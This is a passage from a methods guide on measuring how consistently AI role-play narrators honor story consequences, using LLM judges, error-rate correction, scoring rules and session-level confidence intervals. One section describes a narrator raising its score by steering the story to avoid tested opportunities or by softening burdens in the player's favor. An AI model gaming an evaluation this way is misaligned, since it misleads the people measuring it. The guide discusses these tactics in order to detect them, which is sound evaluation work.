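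LongJudgeBench offers some evidence that judges do better with a definite fact to check against. When judges received reference material, such as a correct answer or an expert's report, their average accuracy across all tasks rose only from 53 to 59 percent, but on tasks that involved checking a final answer it rose from 55 to 82 percent. A ledger entry is like the correct answer in those tasks, because it states the fact that the passage must be consistent with. Adding a detailed rubric to the reference lowered the overall average slightly, to 58 percent.

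For most sessions, the best method is probably to search the transcript turn by turn, then judge each passage in a fresh call that includes the relevant entry and its dated notes. This processes about twice as much text as a single pass over the transcript, but no call exceeds a few thousand tokens. When the judge reports a reversal, a second search should check the turns between the original event and the passage for a cause that the keeper missed. For the rope, that means searching turns 9 to 69, or about 41,000 tokens, in short pieces. Few passages will need this second search because the judge reports few reversals.

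### Testing detection by depth and distance

The effect of length varies so much between judges and tasks that anyone who plans to use a judge on long sessions should measure it directly. They can do this by planting the same error in many places and counting how often the judge finds it. They should separately vary depth, which is how far into the transcript the contradictory passage comes, and distance, which is the number of turns between that passage and the event it contradicts.

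In these 120-turn transcripts, the error is that a character loses a hand and later climbs a rope. The table shows where to put the injury for each combination.

| Rope climb | 5 turns apart | 20 turns apart | 60 turns apart | 100 turns apart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turn 30 | Turn 25 | Turn 10 | Not possible | Not possible |
| Turn 70 | Turn 65 | Turn 50 | Turn 10 | Not possible |
| Turn 110 | Turn 105 | Turn 90 | Turn 50 | Turn 10 |

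The tester should word the injury and the climb identically in every transcript and remove anything else that depends on the character's hands. Otherwise, a scene at turn 40 in which she struggles with a knot would give the judge a more recent cue about the injury and shorten the distance being tested. Each transcript also needs a control version that keeps the climb but omits the injury. Nothing in that version contradicts the climb, so any objection to it is a false alarm.

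The tester plots the share of errors found against distance, with one line for each depth, and shows false alarms separately. The shape of the plot helps identify the cause.

| Result | Likely cause |
|---|---|
| The judge finds nothing once the injury lies before a certain turn | The software cut off the start of the transcript. |
| Detection declines gradually with distance | The judge fails to connect passages that are far apart. |
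| Detection depends on depth but not on distance | The judge reads some parts of the transcript less carefully. |
| Verdicts change with the order of the questions | Earlier verdicts are swaying later ones. |
| Detection is poor even at 5 turns | The cause is probably the rubric, the prompt or the model itself, not length. |

The fourth result requires an extra run in which the judge grades several passages in one conversation. In the last case, the tester should read the judge's comments before changing anything, because the judge may have noticed the error but had nowhere to record it.

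With 20 different transcripts, the nine combinations and three controls require 240 readings, or about 19 million tokens if the judge reads every transcript in full. This sample is large enough to detect a large drop in the judge's accuracy, but not a small one. If the judge finds 16 of 20 errors at some distance, its true detection rate could be from about 58 to 92 percent. A tester with a limited budget can start with the climb at turn 110, which allows all four distances, and add the other depths only if detection falls as distance increases.

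The same transcripts can test the remedies. If the judge receives only the passage and E1, distance should no longer matter, because the turns in between are left out. If detection still falls with distance, the search is probably missing passages. The tester should also repeat the exercise with an omission, such as a guard saying nothing when the character walks through Harl's gate, since a judge that connects a rope with a lost hand across 100 turns may still miss the guard's silence.

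## Checking the judge and calculating a session score

Anyone publishing a score based on a judge's verdicts first needs to know how often the judge is wrong. A judge that misses half of the errors makes every narrator look better than it is, and one that raises many false alarms unfairly lowers the scores of careful narrators. The rule for combining the verdicts matters just as much, because the same six verdicts on Ilse's session can give a score of 0.83 or 0.33.

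### Measuring the judge on known passages

The tester needs two sets of passages with known verdicts. Passages with planted errors are used to measure the judge's recall, and opportunities that at least two people have read and found no error in are used to measure its specificity. Both sets should come from sessions like the ones the judge will grade, and the designer shouldn't have used any of them while writing the judge's prompt.

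The judge's performance should be measured separately for each kind of error. The passages without errors should resemble those with errors, because correctly passing an unrelated chat about the harvest is weak evidence that the judge can tell the two apart.

| Verdict | Planted error | Sound passage that resembles it |
|---|---|---|
| Reversal | Ilse ties a knot with both hands. | She ties it with one hand and her teeth. |
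| Omission | The guards at Harl ignore her. | She gets past them under a hay cart. |
| Premature fading | Tam jokes and gives her one wary glance. | He jokes but won't let her hold the purse. |

A single recall figure would depend on the mix of planted errors. Suppose the judge finds 80 percent of reversals and 40 percent of omissions. With equal numbers of each, its combined recall is 60 percent. Its recall on real sessions would be 53 percent if they contain two omissions for every reversal, as Ilse's does.

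The judge may also find an error but mislabel it, such as calling an omission a reversal. The tester should count this as a found error when estimating the overall error rate, but as a mistake by the judge when reporting the number of errors of each kind.

### Repeating the test and changing the judge

Switching to another judge can change a score even when the narration stays the same. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, July 2026) is an audit of this problem. It compares four sizes of the model Qwen3 and four successive releases of MiniMax M2, with two other models for reference. In three of the four datasets, the judge picks the better of two responses, and in the fourth it grades technical answers on three levels. The table shows the share of correct verdicts.

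| Dataset | Qwen3 1.7B | Qwen3 32B | Best judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLMBar, built to mislead judges | 0.463 | 0.678 | GLM-5.1, 0.900 |
| PandaLM | 0.779 | 0.769 | MiniMax-M2.7, 0.857 |
| Chatbot Arena | 0.625 | 0.688 | mimo-v2-pro, 0.742 |
| Judge's Verdict, graded answers | 0.595 | 0.530 | GLM-5.1, 0.680 |

Of 18 comparisons between neighboring versions, only two showed statistically reliable gains after adjustment for the number of tests, both for the step from Qwen3 1.7B to 4B. None of the nine comparisons between MiniMax releases showed a reliable difference, and accuracy never changed by more than 2.2 points.

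The MiniMax releases may still differ as judges. LLMBar has only 419 examples, too few to detect a two-point change reliably, and judges with similar totals can make different mistakes. The datasets also contain no role-play. But the audit gives good reason not to assume that a newer or larger judge is better at a particular task. An evaluator who switches judges partway through a comparison of narrators should have the new judge regrade the old transcripts. Otherwise, the evaluator could mistake a difference between judges, like the one among the three tested in NCP-Bench, for a difference between narrators.

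Repeated runs show how stable a verdict is, but not whether it is right. Yang and colleagues had the same judge vote several times on each item and took the majority. The votes tended to be wrong on the same items, with error correlations of 0.94 to 0.97 for Qwen3 and 0.66 to 0.71 for MiniMax on LLMBar, where 1 would mean the votes are always right or wrong together. Going from one vote to five raised the accuracy of Qwen3 1.7B only from 0.463 to 0.482. A session judge that calls the walk through Harl's gate sound in all five runs may have missed the ban each time.

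MiniMax-M2.7 changed 14.7 percent of its LLMBar verdicts when the two responses switched places, so the comparison with a rewritten passage needs to be run in both orders.

The audit also found a problem with the software around the judge. When two judges debated their verdicts, accuracy rose by as much as 32 points. But if the program couldn't read a judge's first answer, it recorded a vote for response A. It didn't log how often this happened, so it's unclear how much of the gain came from the debate. A session grader could make a similar mistake by treating an unreadable answer as "no error". It is better to run the judge again and report how many answers remained unreadable.

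### From the flagged rate to the error rate

Once the tester knows the judge's recall and specificity, a formula can correct the share of opportunities the judge flags. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published it in 1978 for medical screening tests, and Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, adapted it to language-model judges. The flagged passages are a mixture of real errors that the judge found and sound passages that it flagged by mistake:

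flagged rate = recall × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Solving for the true rate gives:

true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (recall + specificity − 1)

Suppose a judge flags 12 percent of 1,000 opportunities and has a recall of 0.55, the figure ConStory-Checker reached on planted errors. The true rate is 0.09/0.52, or 17.3 percent, if the judge's specificity is 0.97, but 0.02/0.45, or 4.4 percent, if it is 0.90.

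| Out of 1,000 opportunities | Specificity 0.97 | Specificity 0.90 |
|---|---|---|
| Real errors | 173 | 44 |
| Real errors flagged | 95 | 24 |
| Sound passages flagged | 25 | 96 |
| All flags | 120 | 120 |

The same 120 flags can therefore come from a narrator that made more than 120 errors, or far fewer. A tester who knows only the judge's recall can't tell which. Precision can't replace specificity in the formula, because precision changes with the proportion of sound passages.

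Recall and specificity are themselves estimates, and Lee and colleagues' confidence interval accounts for their uncertainty. If the tester measured recall on 100 planted errors and specificity on 100 cleared passages, the interval around the 17.3 percent runs from about 8 to 24 percent. In this example, uncertainty about specificity contributes about four times as much to the variance as uncertainty about recall, because most opportunities are sound. Extra labeling time should therefore go to cleared passages first. Lee and colleagues suggest labeling a small pilot set, such as ten passages of each type, and using the results to decide how to divide the remaining labeling between the two types.

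*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) states two conditions for its analysis of the formula. The passages used to measure the judge must be independent of those it grades, and the judge's recall and specificity must not add up to 1. If they do, the judge flags errors and sound passages at the same rate, so its flags contain no information and the formula divides by zero.

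### Where the correction breaks down

If the judge flags nothing, the formula's numerator becomes specificity − 1, which is never above zero, so the corrected rate is zero or negative however many errors the judge missed. Zhang and colleagues point this out about the 100 coffee-order conversations that their gate passed despite 23 confirmed defects. They conclude that a gate that flags nothing provides no information about the true rate.

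That is true of a gate whose recall is unknown or close to zero, as theirs was. But if a judge with a proven recall of 0.55 flags nothing in a large batch, that is some evidence that errors are rare. If 10 of 100 opportunities were errors, the chance of this judge missing all of them would be below 1 percent, assuming its misses are independent. A lack of flags in a single session is much weaker evidence, because the judge would miss a lone error 45 percent of the time.

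Zhang and colleagues also calculate that if a gate flags 10 percent of conversations, with a recall of 0.18 to 0.22 and a specificity of 0.95 to 1, the true rate would be between 29 and 56 percent. They present this only as an illustration, because they assumed the specificity and took the recall from recurring problems rather than individual conversations. A session grader who corrects a rate per opportunity needs a recall that is also measured per opportunity.

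Planted errors may also be easier or harder to find than the ones narrators make. A model asked to plant a contradiction may write a conspicuous one, while a narrator's own mistake can appear in half a sentence about something else. In the example with a specificity of 0.97, the estimated true rate would rise from 17 to 33 percent if recall on natural errors were 0.30, and fall to 12 percent if it were 0.80.

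People can check this by reading some of the opportunities the judge did not flag. Suppose they confirm that 95 of the 120 flags are right, then read a random 100 of the other 880 opportunities and find 9 missed errors. That suggests about 79 missed errors among the 880, for a recall of 95/174, or 0.55. It also gives a direct estimate of the true rate, 17.4 percent, without the formula. The estimate is rough, since 9 in 100 is compatible with about 42 to 143 missed errors, but it is based on natural errors. This method also works when the judge flags nothing.

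Lee and colleagues show that the correction remains valid on new material as long as the judge's verdict depends only on whether a response is correct. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) questions whether this holds across models, which matters when comparing narrators. He had two judges mark two models' answers to MMLU-Pro benchmark questions and calculated recall + specificity − 1 for each pairing of judge and model. This score is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a useless one.

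| Subject | Judge | Answers by Gemma 3 12B | Answers by Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Math | Mistral Large | 0.40 | 0.52 |
| Math | Gemma 4 31B | 0.64 | 0.67 |
| Biology | Mistral Large | 0.09 | 0.38 |
| Biology | Gemma 4 31B | 0.18 | 0.53 |

In biology, both judges were much better at marking one model's answers than the other's. Using the same recall and specificity for both models led to the confident but wrong conclusion that the more accurate model was less accurate.

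The same could happen with narrators. Suppose two narrators each make errors at 15 percent of opportunities, but one makes obvious errors and the other makes subtle ones. The judge finds 70 percent of the obvious errors and 40 percent of the subtle ones. With a specificity of 0.97, it flags 13.1 percent of the first narrator's opportunities and 8.6 percent of the second's. If the evaluator corrects both figures using a recall of 0.55, the estimated error rates are 19.3 and 10.7 percent, although both true rates are 15 percent.

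The evaluator should therefore measure the judge separately on each narrator's sessions. Fiedler also tested PPI++, a method that starts from people's verdicts on a sample of one model's responses and adjusts them using the judge's verdicts on the rest. In his simulations, its confidence intervals contained the true value about as often as they should, even when the judge was weak. With PPI++, the evaluator can't save labor by reusing one narrator's sample for another, but the table shows that such reuse is risky anyway.

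### Turning six verdicts into a score

Even if every verdict is correct, the evaluator has to choose how to combine them. In the simplest methods, the evaluator assigns some credit to each opportunity and takes the average.

| Entry | Verdict | Reversals only | Strict | Graded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E1, lost hand | Reversal | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| E2, sprained ankle | Plausible fading | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| E3, Oren's death | Honored | 1 | 1 | 1 |
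| E4, debt | Omission | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| E5, ban from Harl | Omission | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| E6, Tam's distrust | Premature fading | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Score | | 5/6 = 0.83 | 2/6 = 0.33 | 2.5/6 = 0.42 |

The first rule counts only reversals as failures, so the forgotten debt and the unnoticed ban earn full credit. It is useful for measuring whether the narrator contradicts itself, but a narrator could score 1 by never mentioning an old event again. The strict and graded scores both penalize the omissions and differ only in how they score the narration about Tam. For a headline number, the graded score is the best choice, with the strict score reported beside it.

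A score can also give serious consequences more weight. Suppose the keeper rated the hand and Oren's death as high, the ankle as low and the other three as medium. With weights of 3, 2 and 1, the graded score becomes 5/13, or 0.38. It hardly changes because the narration honored one of the two most serious consequences and reversed the other. If a narrator dropped both of the most serious consequences and honored the other four, weighting would lower its score from 0.67 to 0.54. The exact weights are a matter of judgment, so the keeper should set them in advance and publish the unweighted score too.

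#### Errors per 10,000 words

In ConStory-Bench, Li and colleagues instead divide the number of contradictions in a story by its length in units of 10,000 words, then average over all of a model's stories. Ilse's session has one contradiction in 60,000 words, which gives 0.17. Of the 21 systems in their results, only GPT-5-Reasoning did better, with 0.113, and the next best was Gemini-2.5-Pro, with 0.305. Ilse's narrator would therefore appear to be among the best, even though it mishandled four of six consequences.

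Counting the omissions and the premature fading as well would raise the figure to 0.67 and move the session from second to ninth. Neither ranking is fair, since the other systems wrote much shorter stories without a player and the checker misses many errors. But the difference shows that the ranking depends heavily on what counts as an error.

Adjusting for length makes sense when stories differ in length. GPT-4o and GPT-5-Reasoning both averaged 0.09 errors per story, but GPT-4o's stories were about 1,200 words long and GPT-5-Reasoning's about 9,000. But in role-play, most words have nothing to do with any ledger entry, so a narrator that doubled its word count by adding description would halve its error rate per word without honoring any more consequences.

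Li and colleagues also rank the stories written for each prompt by their length divided by one plus the number of errors, which rewards length even more. By that formula, Ilse's session scores 30,000, while a flawless session of 25,000 words would score only 25,000. For consequences, the number of opportunities is a better denominator than the number of words.

#### Survival to the first conflict

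NCP-Bench ends a run at the first conflict, so the length of the run can serve as a score. This has some appeal because one glaring contradiction may spoil a player's trust in the whole story. The score also uses sessions that end without an error, counting their length as the minimum time to a first conflict.

Ilse's session survives until turn 70 of 120, but the rope is the first of the six opportunities, so survival is zero when measured in opportunities. Survival also ignores everything after the rope, so it is best reported as an extra figure, counted in opportunities.

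#### Ratings with merits and penalties

Zong and colleagues have a judge rate EvolvingWorld simulations on 20 metrics, using a separate prompt for each. Each rating starts at 50. The judge adds 1 to 10 points for each merit, subtracts 1 to 10 for each fault, and limits the result to between 0 and 100.

This makes the judge list its reasons, but merits can cancel out errors. If the judge gave Ilse's session 10 points for the widow's refusal and took off 10 for the rope, the rating would return to 50, the same as for a session with nothing notable. The upper limit can hide errors completely. With 80 points of merits and 20 of errors, the sum is 110, so the session gets a perfect 100. Long sessions have more room for merits, and Claude-4.6-Opus averaged above 95 on 8 of the 11 character metrics.

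Zong and colleagues also deduct points when a model breaks the required output format and the simulation stops. The instruction-following score loses up to 50 points, but the deduction shrinks the longer the model ran before failing, to about 11 points after 100 calls. They also recalculate the metrics tied to the failed task as if the simulation had one more scene with a score of zero, so an average of 80 over nine scenes would become 72.

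A session evaluator should also report the number of crashed sessions separately, because a crash is not a dropped consequence. It should still count the opportunities that came before each crash, since leaving those sessions out would inflate the score of a narrator that crashes in difficult scenes.

### Avoiding opportunities

A narrator can raise any score based on opportunities by avoiding those opportunities. Suppose Ilse finds a staircase where the rope was, and a flood closes the road to Harl. The reversal and one of the omissions disappear, so the graded score rises from 2.5/6 to 2.5/4, or 0.63, even though the narrator has honored no more consequences than before.

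A narrator can also inflate its score by returning to a consequence it handles well. If Ilse struggles with ten knots and then climbs the rope with two hands, counting every scene equally gives E1 a score of 10/11. Averaging the scenes within each entry, then averaging the entries, prevents E1 from dominating the session score. But E1 still scores 10/11, so the report should list reversals separately.

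To reveal avoidance, the evaluator should report how many entries the session never tested and how many opportunities it had per 100 turns. These figures can mislead, because a player may choose to stay away from Harl. The forced test scenes described earlier offer a fairer comparison, because if every narrator has to play a scene at the gate, none can gain by avoiding it.

### Which side the errors favor

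All four errors in Ilse's session help the player. She climbs as though she had both hands, enters a town that banned her, hears nothing about her debt and gets a joke from a man she let down. The narrator may have forgotten these events, or it may tend to make things easier for the player. If it were forgetting at random, the errors should not favor either side.

Every entry in the ledger is a burden for Ilse, so forgetting any of them helps her. The chance that all four errors would help her is therefore not one in 16, which would be true only if each error were equally likely to help or hurt. The test assumes that errors can go either way, so the ledger also needs benefits that would hurt her if forgotten, such as a favor that a smuggler owes her or a reward the magistrate promised.

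The evaluator should then compare error rates, not numbers of errors. These two narrators make the same number of errors overall.

| Narrator | Errors on burdens | Errors on benefits | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 of 100 | 20 of 100 | Forgetting |
| B | 30 of 100 | 10 of 100 | Softening |

If narrator A had faced 150 burdens and 50 benefits, the same 20 percent error rate would have produced 30 errors in the player's favor and 10 against. These counts would look just like narrator B's, and only dividing them by the number of opportunities would show the difference.

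Players' reminders can also cause a difference between the rates for benefits and burdens. Players have a reason to mention a favor a smuggler owes them but no reason to mention a debt they owe, so the narrator gets more reminders of benefits. The evaluator can limit the comparison to opportunities where the player gave no reminder, or use forced scenes that give equally little information about benefits and burdens. The benefits and burdens should also be about equally serious and equally far back in the session.

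### Why sessions are the unit

A confidence interval shows how much a score might change with another sample. The usual formulas assume independent observations, but opportunities within a session are not independent. If a summary drops the ban on Harl at turn 60, every later visit to Harl is likely to go wrong for the same reason. Passages from the same session also share a player, a setting and a style of play.

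If each session has *k* opportunities and the correlation between verdicts in the same session is *r*, a common approximation for the number of independent opportunities is the total divided by 1 + (*k* − 1) × *r*. With a correlation of 0.3, 600 opportunities from 100 sessions are equivalent to about 240 independent ones, while 600 from 20 sessions are equivalent to only about 62. Adding sessions therefore helps much more than grading more passages in the same ones.

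*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) shows how to calculate an interval that allows for this. In that study, a judge decided whether pairs of comments from different reviewers of a scientific paper were similar. It was right about 61 of 70 similar pairs and 91 of 94 dissimilar ones. The researchers resampled the 82 papers rather than the 65,704 pairs. The same steps work with sessions:

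1. Draw as many sessions as the batch contains, at random and with replacement, so that some appear twice and others not at all.
2. Calculate the flagged rate from all the opportunities in the drawn sessions.
3. Draw new values for recall and specificity that reflect how many passages the tester used to measure them.
4. Apply the correction and save the result.
5. Repeat this 10,000 times and take the range that contains the middle 95 percent of the results.

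The method doesn't protect against a wrong assumption about the judge. The study measured its judge's error rates on pairs that included AI reviews, then assumed the same rates applied to pairs of human reviews. The paper describes this assumption as plausible but untested.

To compare two narrators, the evaluator should give both the same starting ledgers and test scenes, and resample the matching sessions together. A single session isn't enough to calculate an interval for a narrator. The 0.42 applies only to Ilse's session, and another session with the same narrator could score very differently.

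### What to report

The table lists the minimum a reader needs to interpret a score, with values from the hand grading of Ilse's session. The credit range comes from the three keepers' schedules for Tam's distrust.

| Item | Ilse's session |
|---|---|
| Sessions graded, and sessions that broke off | 1 graded, 0 broken off |
| Ledger entries, and entries never tested | 6 entries, 0 untested |
| Opportunities | 6 in 120 turns |
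| Each verdict | 1 honored, 1 plausible fading, 1 premature fading, 2 omissions, 1 reversal |
| Explained changes and unresolved cases | 0 and 0 |
| Strict and graded scores | 0.33 and 0.42 (graded range 0.39 to 0.50) |
| Full credits where the consequence no longer had to show | 1 (E2) |
| Direction of errors | 4 of 6 burdens; no benefits to compare |
| Judge's model, version and prompt | No judge |
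| Recall and specificity for each verdict, with sample sizes | No judge |
| Verdicts that changed on a repeat run or with another judge | No judge |
| Unreadable answers | No judge |
| Flagged rate and corrected rate | No judge |
| Confidence interval, by session | Not possible with one session |
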